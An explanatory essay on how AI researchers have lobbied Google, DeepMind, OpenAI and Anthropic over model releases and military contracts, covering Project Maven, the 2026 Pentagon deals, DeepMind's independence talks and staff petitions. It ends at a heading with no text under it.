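# How AI researchers have lobbied their own companies' leaders on safety decisions, and why private persuasion seldom changes contracts

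## How employees try to influence a decision they do not control

Internal advocacy is when employees try to change, from inside the company, a decision they have no authority over. It happens at most large companies. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the advocates are often the researchers who made the product, and they usually try to change who may use it and for what. These companies are Google, whose research unit DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) builds the Gemini models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

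AI researchers have written to executives, asked for private meetings, circulated petitions and recruited senior colleagues to their side. Sometimes they wanted to delay or change the release of a model. Most of the well-documented disputes were over contracts, often with military customers, and the researchers wanted their employer to hold to its red lines, the uses of its AI that it says it will not allow. These were mainly mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

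### Who decides on a release

The companies have published a good deal about how they decide to release a new model. At OpenAI, the staff who test a model send their results to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. In a progress update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

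Anthropic relies more on one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves the relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model based on the company's risk assessments, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as revised in July 2026. If the case for going ahead depends partly on marginal risk (roughly, how much danger the model adds to what other companies' models already create), the board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

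At Google, a committee called Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model launches, and the applications that other teams build on the models have separate launch reviews (Google, 2026). For models that reach certain danger thresholds, Google DeepMind (2025) added a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the safety case before general release.

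Researchers have a recognised role in safety reviews because the reviewers depend on their tests. They can also see some of the results. An OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the findings and of the advisory group's recommendation, and Anthropic shares its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 staff. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can therefore give evidence to someone whose job is to read it, even though the researcher doesn't make the decision.

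### Who decides on a contract

A different part of the company handles contracts. At a large technology firm, a product or cloud sales team usually finds the customer and negotiates the price and scope of the work, and lawyers draft the terms. Policy staff, who manage government relations and the company's rules on permitted use, advise on whether the terms fit those rules. The chief executive or a senior deputy approves anything large or politically awkward, and the board seldom looks at a single contract unless it is very big. An executive may ask the head of research for an opinion, but the deal does not need that person's signature. AI companies publish much less about this process than about releases, so any detailed account of how it works at a particular company is partly guesswork.

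The release rules mostly don't catch worrying contracts. OpenAI's safety review applies to new frontier models (the most capable ones), to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to deployment changes so significant that existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Selling a model already on the market to one more customer does not necessarily count as any of these. The review also covers different dangers from those that make a contract worrying. The 2025 framework concentrates on biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model could pass review on all of these risks and still be sold to a government that wants it for surveillance.

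Anthropic is a partial exception, since its Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts. But the officer checks them for consistency with the scaling policy, which deals with catastrophic risks from the models themselves. A contract can pass that review and still permit something that many of the company's researchers would object to.

### The life of a contract

An employee's influence over a contract depends heavily on timing. During negotiation the wording is still open, and changing a sentence takes little more than an argument with the customer. But this is also when researchers know least. Drafts circulate among the sales team, the lawyers and a few executives, and secrecy around military work can restrict access further. Everyone else finds out if an executive tells them or somebody leaks the news. When Google was negotiating with the Pentagon in 2026, employees organised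 an open letter after news of the likely deal leaked, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

Once a contract is signed, its wording is fixed, and much depends on which sentences are binding provisions, meaning wording that creates a duty one party can enforce, and which only state intent. An employee who won an executive's sympathy during the negotiation could check whether it led to a clause only if they were allowed to read the contract. Many Google staff did not know that a contract existed. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly announced the negotiation or the signing, and that the closest thing to a reply was a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

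The parties can still amend a signed contract, but only if both agree. The company has lost its strongest leverage, the option of not signing, and the customer needs a reason to reopen the text, such as keeping a supplier's goodwill or ending a public row. Renegotiation does happen. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in 2026 for a "sloppy and opportunistic" Pentagon deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

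Finally, the contract comes up for renewal or expires. The company can then leave without breaking a promise or asking the customer's permission, as Google did with Project Maven, its drone-imagery contract, after staff protests in 2018. Everyone knows about the work by then, so employees can petition against something specific. But while they wait, the customer keeps using the technology on the original terms. Many US government contracts also give the government an option to extend them, and a supplier that has agreed to this cannot simply decline.

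### Informal and formal channels

Employees can try to influence a decision through informal channels, such as messages, lunches, petitions or chat threads, where nobody is required to answer or act. Formal channels, such as launch reviews, ethics reviews, board votes and legally required reporting processes, have defined powers or duties.

AI companies offer their staff formal channels. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework, or a concern about how the company is applying it, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate such reports. Anthropic's commitments are more detailed. Staff can report anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company must investigate promptly, document its findings, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. Complaints about the officer must go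 to at least one board member. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also list an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

These protections are real, but the investigations are triggered by a possible breach of an existing company rule. A researcher who thinks the company is about to sign a contract that is a serious mistake but breaks none of its rules has no violation to report. The researcher could post on a forum, but the duty to investigate covers reports of noncompliance, not suggestions. An ordinary researcher also cannot easily get the rules changed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy, and the board approves them. At OpenAI, those who may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework are the Safety Advisory Group,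 the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief security and compliance officers, the general counsel and the executive leadership.

Employees who cannot make a decision themselves have to persuade those who can, and persuasion works better through an executive sponsor. This is a senior leader who takes up the employees' request and uses their own standing to support it. The sponsor can raise the matter in meetings that the researchers cannot attend, and a chief executive will find a trusted colleague harder to ignore than a petition. In 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the Pentagon contract through Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. But even a senior sponsor is still using an informal channel if they have no authority over the contract.

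### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for this kind of conflict in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A customer who dislikes what a firm is doing can stop buying from it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). For an employee, exit means resigning and voice means objecting while staying. Hirschman's formal theory was about consumers. According to the history *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, the economists Freeman and Medoff first applied it to employees in a 1984 book, though people had been writing about employee voice for a century before either book.

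Hirschman argued that a believable threat to leave can strengthen voice, because the firm then stands to lose something by ignoring the complaint. But where leaving is easy, people have less reason to complain, and those who care most may leave first. If an AI company's most worried researchers resign over one contract, fewer people remain to object to the next. Those who resign also can no longer use the threat of leaving to influence the company.

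In a follow-up essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1974) reconsidered the time and effort that voice normally takes. Everyone enjoys a better policy whether or not they fought for it, so people are tempted to leave the fighting to others. A colleague may agree with a petition, for example, but not sign it. Hirschman thought matters of public interest were different because people can find taking part rewarding in itself. Customers will buy elsewhere if a firm's food gets less tasty, but they will speak up if it is a health hazard. His main example was shareholders, whom Wall Street traditionally advised to sell their stock if they disliked a company's management. When campaigners began to press General Motors over matters of public concern in 1970, the universities that held shares in such companies generally decided to keep them and use their influence at shareholder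 meetings.

Disputes over AI contracts seem to fit this argument well, since changing jobs does not protect a researcher from the mass surveillance they fear. Voice can also convey much more than exit, as Hirschman argued about services whose quality is hard to judge. An executive learns very little from a silent resignation but can learn from a memo which clause is wrong and what could replace it.

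### How much leverage researchers have

AI researchers may have unusual leverage because few people have experience training the largest models, such researchers are hard to replace, and rival companies want to hire them. Their threat to leave should therefore be more believable than most employees', and ignoring it should do the company more harm.

Direct evidence that AI companies change decisions to keep researchers who might leave is limited. Rivals do hire such people. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 article, reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led its work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), left for Anthropic, and that Lilian Weng, a safety lead, later joined a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. These departures show that researchers had somewhere to go, but not that OpenAI changed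 a decision to keep them.

However, Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven (not the Fortune reporter), said in 2026 that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers' position, and that companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers. She also said that Google had learned from Maven to make organising harder, and had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This may apply less to the few senior researchers whom a competitor would hire immediately, but they have few likely employers with different policies. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's, letting the military use their AI for any lawful purpose, which makes a threat to leave on principle less convincing. Nolan named Anthropic as the only AI lab to have refused.

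### The limits of the evidence

Companies rarely publish their internal arguments, so the record is largely leaked emails, anonymous interviews and accounts by people who lost the argument. Leakers choose which emails to release. Anonymous sources may be truthful, but outsiders cannot easily check their claims. For example, the figure of about a thousand signatures on the Google letter comes from one unnamed researcher, and Google did not answer Fortune's request for comment. The people who lost know what they asked for and what they were told, but they were usually not in the room when the executives decided, and they may overrate how close they came to winning. The contracts are also often public only in part.

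OpenAI promised to renegotiate after staff dissent, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Nobody outside the company can say with much confidence which of these mattered, or whether any one of them would have been enough.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that quiet successes go unreported. If a researcher persuades an executive to have a bad clause removed by a lawyer, there is no leak or open letter, and the researcher and the executive both have good reason to keep it private. Private persuasion may therefore work more often than it does in the known cases. But quiet failures, in which a researcher sends a worried message, gets a polite reply and goes back to work, also go unreported and are probably more common.

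## Google's drone-imagery contract, 2018

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage and other imagery. Google worked on it for about 18 months and left after thousands of its employees objected. This is probably the best-known case of staff getting an AI company out of a military contract, although they won less than that suggests.

The Pentagon's Maven programme began in April 2017, after officials watched a demonstration of software that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), Kraus's review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts this history. The military had a vast amount of imagery from about 1,100 drones. According to The Intercept (2018), it wanted software to help analysts interpret the images and so improve the targeting of air strikes on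 the Islamic State. Google won a share of the work in September 2017.

Google described the job in gentler terms, saying its software flagged images for a person to review, and Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, spoke of scanning footage for landmines, as Data Center Knowledge reported. Both descriptions may well be accurate. Labeling a truck can help somebody decide to fire at it, and much of the argument inside Google was about whether software that did only the labeling counted as weapons work.

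### Secrecy and the disputed price

Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, and the subcontract barred press releases without mutual consent. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, explained this to colleagues in September 2017, in emails later reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). She also warned that the news would get out eventually, and asked whether it would be better to release it on Google's own terms. Google did not announce the contract, and most staff outside the cloud division knew nothing about Maven until February 2018, five months after the signing, when questions spread on internal message boards. Gizmodo and The Intercept made the story public in March.

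Greene then told a staff meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. But in her emails, Black put the whole deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and wrote that as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept read the last figure as Google's expected revenue, but Black may have meant the budget for the whole programme, on which Amazon also worked.

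The contract's size mattered because Greene was presenting Maven as a minor project. Staff might accept a $9 million experiment but not the start of a large military business, which is how the sales team saw it. Black connected Maven to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. She added that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

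The wrong figure also damaged trust. Greene's staff had already read the larger figures in the news when she admitted in an internal note on June 8 that the contract "actually was a different number" and that she had not always had accurate information. She wrote that she had held back the correction because it would leak and start another round of press coverage.

### What senior people did in private

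Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, was on the September email chain, so she knew about Maven months before most of the researchers who later protested. She wrote that weapons and AI together would be "red meat to the media" and urged her colleagues to protect the positive image that Google Cloud had built around "Humanistic AI". In the published messages, she advised on how to present the deal and did not ask anyone to drop it. Those messages are only part of one conversation, and she may have said more elsewhere.

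Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, was more openly uneasy. He disclosed in May 2018 that he had signed a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), he supported selling the defence industry some services, such as Gmail, but had reservations about using AI for autonomous weapons. His objection did not settle whether to renew the Maven contract, because Google could argue that a system that flags images for human review is not an autonomous weapon.

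Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had the best access to the company's leaders. The New York Times reported in May 2018 that he had discussed Maven extensively with his cofounder Larry Page and with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. But Brin told staff it was better for peace if the world's armed forces worked with international companies like Google than if they relied only on nationalistic defence contractors. Employees hoping for his support would have found that he understood their complaint but disagreed with it. DeepMind executives were much closer to the protesters' position and said they completely opposed military and surveillance work, but the contract belonged to Google Cloud, which they did not run.

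No published account shows Li, Dean or Brin asking Pichai to end the contract.

A less famous group of nine engineers in the cloud division got further early in 2018, when they refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from others on a network. Google needed it, or something like it, to win work involving sensitive military data. One source told Bloomberg News that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said he would postpone the feature after hearing the engineers' objections. Another source said the engineers had managed to reduce its scope (*Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts*, 2018).

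Like Li and Dean, the engineers raised their objections inside the company, but they also refused to do work that the sales plan required. Their power was still limited, because the feature was not very difficult and Google could have assigned other people to build it. Bloomberg News could not establish whether the company had dropped the feature. But colleagues began calling the engineers the "Group of Nine" and treating them as heroes, and current and former employees said their refusal helped set off the larger protests.

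### The petition and the resignations

The petition's signatories asked Pichai to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. Shane and Wakabayashi reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (2018) that more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed by early April. The total later passed 4,000, or roughly 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff.

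Greene defended Maven at a meeting soon after the news broke, and Google later held several sessions at which supporters and opponents spoke. In the staff debate that drew the most attention, Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher and a leading opponent, argued against the project, while Greene and Vint Cerf, a Google vice president who had helped design the internet, argued for it. An employee who attended the sessions told Gizmodo (2018) that speakers had stressed how hard it was to write a policy on the ethical use of machine learning. Google had promised staff an update on such a policy within a few weeks, but by mid-May they had not received one.

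About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to AI in drone warfare. Others thought executives had become less open and less willing to listen, and one said they could no longer recommend Google as a place to work. Many wrote accounts of why they were leaving, combining what Hirschman called exit and voice. Colleagues collected these accounts in an internal document, and its contents soon reached reporters.

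Outside the company, more than 700 academics signed a letter calling on Google to end the contract and on its parent company, Alphabet, to commit not to develop military technology. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, started a petition aimed at Google, Amazon and IBM.

### What Google conceded

Greene announced at the cloud division's weekly meeting on June 1 that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The work would continue until then, though the petitioners had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately.

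Accounts differ on what else Greene promised. An email to the petition's signatories that afternoon quoted her as saying that Google "will not pursue similar DoD [Department of Defense] contracts". The Intercept, citing several people who knew of the decision, reported that Google had not committed to forgoing other military AI contracts. Both accounts could be right, because Greene had not defined "similar". Her spoken assurance at a staff meeting was also not binding, and Google was still competing for two much larger Pentagon cloud contracts.

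Google published its AI principles the following week. They included four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk of harm Google could go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and anything else with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them;
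- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of human rights and international law.

This wording might not have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of image-labelling software was to save analysts from tedious work. The surveillance clause had a similar weakness. In Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, Peter Asaro, who had organised the academics' letter, pointed out that international norms on espionage and drone surveillance are in dispute. A promise to respect them therefore leaves a lot to whoever interprets them.

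In the same document, Google promised to continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. This was close to Dean's position and fell far short of a ban on military work. The resemblance does not prove that he shaped the text, but Google answered the petitioners' second demand with a policy that a senior moderate could support.

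Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and its business decisions. But they were a company policy that Google had made on its own, and no outside party could enforce them. The staff organisers seem to have understood the risk, since they told colleagues in their victory email to look closely at how Google would govern the principles and to make sure that employees were not "cut out of the process". Google removed the limits on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

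### Where the work went

In March 2019, as the contract was ending, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, confirmed to staff that Google would not renew it. Walker wrote that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier, and Google had worked with the Pentagon on the handover.

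Google could reasonably say that renting out basic computing is different from building image-recognition software for drones, but the drone software also remained in use. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the Maven team then kept using them while a different company maintained them. The largest staff protest in Google's history up to then had only moved the work elsewhere. The work stopped when Apple bought the other company in early 2020 and ended it. That company was almost certainly Xnor.ai, a start-up whose part in Maven ended after Apple acquired it, as Wingfield and Gold reported in *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition*.

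Maven itself grew, with the data company Palantir building its main software platform. All the US armed services now use it, and in the first half of 2026 it reportedly supported American operations against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president. Employees who wanted no part in drone warfare had partly succeeded by March 2019, but anyone who hoped to keep AI out of it had achieved very little.

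### Which pressure worked

Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now, according to three sources quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She added that Google had taken on the project when it was seeking military work more aggressively. Her account is the best direct evidence available of the reason for the decision, because she was the executive who had spent three months defending the contract, although "backlash" covers both the staff and the press.

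Judging by the dates, publicity seems to have been important. The petition had thousands of signatures by early April, but the policy did not change. In mid-May, Gizmodo wrote that employee pressure had done little to sway the company. The resignations then became news, the leaked sales emails appeared on May 31, and Greene made her announcement the next morning. But companies do not usually make such decisions overnight, and Google had been drafting rules on the use of AI since at least February. It had told the New York Times that the new principles would rule out AI in weaponry. Renewing Maven would have been very awkward for executives about to publish those principles, even without the leaked emails.

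The influence of the press is also hard to separate from that of the staff, because reporters relied on employees for accounts of the internal debates and resignations, and probably for the emails. Li had privately warned in September of the kind of coverage that followed, but the contract continued until that coverage apparently stopped it.

The protests also made Maven less valuable to Google. If Google wanted it mainly as a route to larger contracts, it had less reason to keep it once those contracts became less likely. The nine engineers had delayed a feature that Google might need for JEDI. In April, a senior defence official had called Google's internal ambivalence "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. Google was already unlikely to win JEDI, and it withdrew in October 2018, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some required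 certifications.

By letting the contract expire, Google ended the row while giving up little. It could finish the work, collect its money and keep its word to ECS and to the Pentagon, whose goodwill it still wanted. It also avoided showing staff that they could break a signed deal. Google benefited at once, as the organisers were celebrating by that afternoon, nine months before the work had to stop. Cancellation would have ended the work sooner but might have led to a dispute over the terms, and it would have made Google look unreliable to its other government customers. How much cancelling would have harmed Google is unknown, because the Pentagon withheld all of the roughly 5,000 pages on Maven that The Intercept (2019) had requested under freedom of information law.

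The case is weak evidence that private persuasion by senior figures works. Dean's and DeepMind's objections may have made the decision easier for Pichai, but nothing on the public record shows that they caused it. There is better evidence that open pressure worked, although Google could make the concession without serious harm to its business.

### Why the same workforce has less leverage in 2026

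Google's staff tried again in April 2026, when the company was negotiating to put its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. More than 580 employees signed a letter to Pichai, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web. The number later reached about a thousand, a quarter of the Maven total, though the company had grown a great deal since then. Google signed the deal while its researchers were still protesting, according to Bloomberg News' *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

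Part of the explanation is that organising has become harder. The layoffs and closed mailing lists that former employee Laura Nolan described would keep numbers down. A Google DeepMind researcher also told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that some colleagues did not know about the letter. Others may be afraid to sign. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned that October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and damage to their careers, and that in principle she could never criticise the company (王, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, 2026, a Chinese account of the interviews). Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation.

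By 2021, when Google was pursuing another large Pentagon cloud contract, its management was also ready for protests. In 2018 executives had seemed surprised that Maven was so controversial, according to Tyler Breisacher, a developer who resigned over it. Fortune (2021) quoted Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, as saying that Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" by the Maven protesters, and took him to be suggesting that they were now better prepared. Brown worked for the customer and clearly disliked the protests, but Breisacher, who was on the other side, gave a similar account of 2018.

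Refusing the Pentagon has also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could walk away from Maven, one small contract, without the government punishing it. By 2026 it had a share of that later $9 billion cloud programme and had supplied its Gemini models to three million Pentagon personnel. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars or discourages defence contractors from using a company's products, after Anthropic refused similar terms. Google's leaders can point out that competitors have already agreed, but they could have made a similar argument in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft were willing to do Maven's work.

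These assessments come largely from people who opposed the 2026 deal, and they may overstate how much leverage employees had in 2018. About 5 per cent of the workforce backed the 2018 protest and a dozen people resigned, but the contract was also small and had an end date, so executives could easily yield by letting it expire. In 2026 employees were asking Google to turn down a customer for its most important AI models, and executives had no contract close enough to expiry to make the same offer. Some of the apparent loss of leverage probably reflects this larger request. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune had already settled for asking for less, and hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to get the company's leaders to commit to more transparency.

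## DeepMind's no-weapons promise and its bid for independence, 2014 to 2025

The DeepMind researchers who opposed the 2026 deal worked for a lab whose founders had tried to rule out military work twelve years earlier. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. TIME reported in 2024 that when Google bought the lab in 2014, DeepMind's leaders secured a promise that nobody would ever use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. They then spent years trying to make the lab legally independent of Google.

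The people lobbying in this case were executives. Unlike most employees, they could take their arguments straight to Google's chief executive, but they had no more authority than the Maven petitioners to make Google agree.

### What Google promised in 2014

Neither company has published the promise, so its legal form is uncertain. In 2025 an interviewer said to Hassabis that he had signed a contract ruling out military use, and Hassabis did not dispute it. The sale agreement may well have included such a clause, but it would have been hard to enforce. If Google made the promise to DeepMind as a company, Google controlled both parties after the sale and could release itself. If it made the promise to the selling shareholders, they might have had a claim, though nobody seems to have brought one. The founders would have had to sue their own employer and show a court what they had lost when an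 army used the software.

The promise also depended on people being able to tell which technology was DeepMind's. That was easy in 2014, when the lab was a separate research group in another country. It became much harder in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI research team, Google Brain. Without the text of the promise, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers everything the merged unit builds, including Gemini, or only what descends from the original lab's work.

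The founders had also wanted an independent ethics board to govern how Google used their work. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2026 that the board was reportedly a condition of the sale, and that the company effectively abandoned it after one informal meeting in 2015. That meeting was apparently the one at SpaceX described in Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, heard DeepMind's plans and then backed a new competitor, OpenAI. Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review* of the biography.

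That meeting exposed a difficulty with outside oversight. A useful board member had to understand advanced AI and be independent of Google, but in 2015 many people who met both conditions had AI ambitions of their own. DeepMind would have had to show its most sensitive plans to possible rivals.

The founders won both concessions while they could still refuse to sell. They lost that leverage once the sale closed, much as a company does when it signs a contract with a customer.

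### The attempt to leave Google's control

Hassabis and his colleagues then sought protection that would not depend on Google's goodwill. They negotiated for years, largely in secret. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had failed.

Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Their reason was that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), which summarised the Journal's report. In the version Mallaby describes, a semi-independent board would have overseen the separated lab.

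The founders were thinking mainly about AGI, but the structure would also have mattered for weapons. The directors of a nonprofit-style body normally have a duty to its stated purpose, whereas Google's directors answer to shareholders. Depending on the licensing terms, Google's cloud division might have needed the lab's agreement to sell DeepMind's models to an army. The lab would then have had its own board and a legal right to object to sales that broke the 2014 promise.

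Pichai refused. DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had called off the talks, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Fudzilla guessed, reasonably, that Google wanted to keep control of the technology. Pichai had called AI the key to the company's future, and Alphabet had invested billions of dollars in it. DeepMind's leaders had little to offer Alphabet in return for giving up control of its best-known AI lab.

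DeepMind's founders could have threatened to resign. Hassabis would have been very hard to replace, so his threat to harm Google by leaving would have been believable. But Google owned the lab, its computers and everything it had already invented, so he could not have taken the technology somewhere safer.

DeepMind's leaders had asked for a board partly outside Google's control. Singh reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review the lab's work instead. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which ended most of the lab's remaining independence. Hassabis, who had lost the argument over independence, took on a much larger job inside Google as head of the combined unit.

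### The weapons pledge of 2018

While those negotiations were still going on, DeepMind signed a public pledge against one kind of military AI, lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, organised the pledge, and its president, Max Tegmark, announced it at an AI conference in Stockholm on July 18, 2018. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then, and the total has since reached 5,218.

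The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) states that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine". The signatories gave a moral reason, that such a killing might leave nobody culpable, and a practical one, that these weapons would be dangerously destabilising and could easily start an arms race. They called on governments to pass laws against the weapons. Since no such laws existed, they promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using them, and not to "support" anyone who did.

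DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, but Google did not. All three DeepMind founders signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean and Jay Yagnik, a vice president of Google AI. The Future of Life Institute's list also includes many DeepMind scientists and Google engineers. Meredith Whittaker, who had argued against Maven in Google's staff debate, signed under her New York University affiliation.

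The pledge was much narrower than the 2014 promise. It did not cover the drones of the time, which people controlled, or systems that only defend against other weapons, as Conn explained for the institute in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). DeepMind could have sold software to an army for analysing surveillance footage without breaking the pledge, but the sale would have broken the promise it had obtained from Google.

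The pledge was also unenforceable. It has no penalty or means of checking compliance, and it doesn't define "support". That omission became important in 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. A signatory who stayed at Google could say that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons is different from supporting them. Alex Turner, who had campaigned against the deal, thought this was an evasion. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he argued that people who build AI for a military that wants such weapons, with no power to restrict how it uses the AI, are supporting their development. He wanted the signatories to either explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, renounce it, or resign. Dean left Google that August, but no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon deal.

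Turner reads the text more strictly than it requires. By that standard, anyone who improves a general-purpose product might be supporting every use a customer makes of it. But the signatories had promised to hold themselves to a "high standard" because the law did not, and that promise would mean very little if they could supply the AI as long as somebody else built the weapon.

### The staff letter of 2024

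By 2024 the 2014 promise had little visible effect. Google had sold cloud software containing DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's defence ministry. In April of that year, TIME revealed that Google had a direct contract with the ministry under Project Nimbus, a wider agreement to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. One DeepMind employee told the magazine that the lab might once have been unhappy about military work but that "this isn't really our decision any more".

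Nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter dated May 16. They wrote that it was not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict, but they linked to the report on Google's contract and to articles alleging that the Israeli military used AI for mass surveillance and to choose bombing targets in Gaza. They asked DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

- investigate claims that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud;
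- cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology;
- create a body responsible for keeping military customers away from it in future.

In the passages that TIME published, the signatories appealed to DeepMind's mission statement and Google's AI principles, the company-wide policy adopted after Maven, but did not mention the 2014 promise. If the rest of the letter did not mention it either, they were relying on the weaker commitment, because the principles ruled out certain applications but allowed Google to sell AI to militaries. They may have had no choice, since staff had probably never seen the terms of the sale.

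Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Google separately told the magazine that Nimbus was for ordinary government work on its commercial cloud, not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

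The complaint was about what Google Cloud sold, so Ibrahim's assurance about what DeepMind would build did not address it. Ibrahim's point about customers was stronger, because a use policy written into a contract is binding. But only Google could enforce the policy, and several Google workers had told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what government customers did. Google might therefore never find out about a prohibited use that it had the right to stop. A signatory complained that Google's statement on Nimbus was so "specifically unspecific" that nobody knew what it meant.

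Three months after the letter, Google had met none of its demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter. About 5 per cent of DeepMind's staff had signed, roughly the same share as had signed the Maven petition at Google. But Maven was a small contract close to its end, and the 2018 petitioners had written to the man who could drop it. The DeepMind staff wrote to their own leaders and said they believed these leaders shared their concerns. Even if they did, Nimbus belonged to the cloud division, and DeepMind's leaders had already failed to win the independence that might have given them a say over it.

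### The limits disappear

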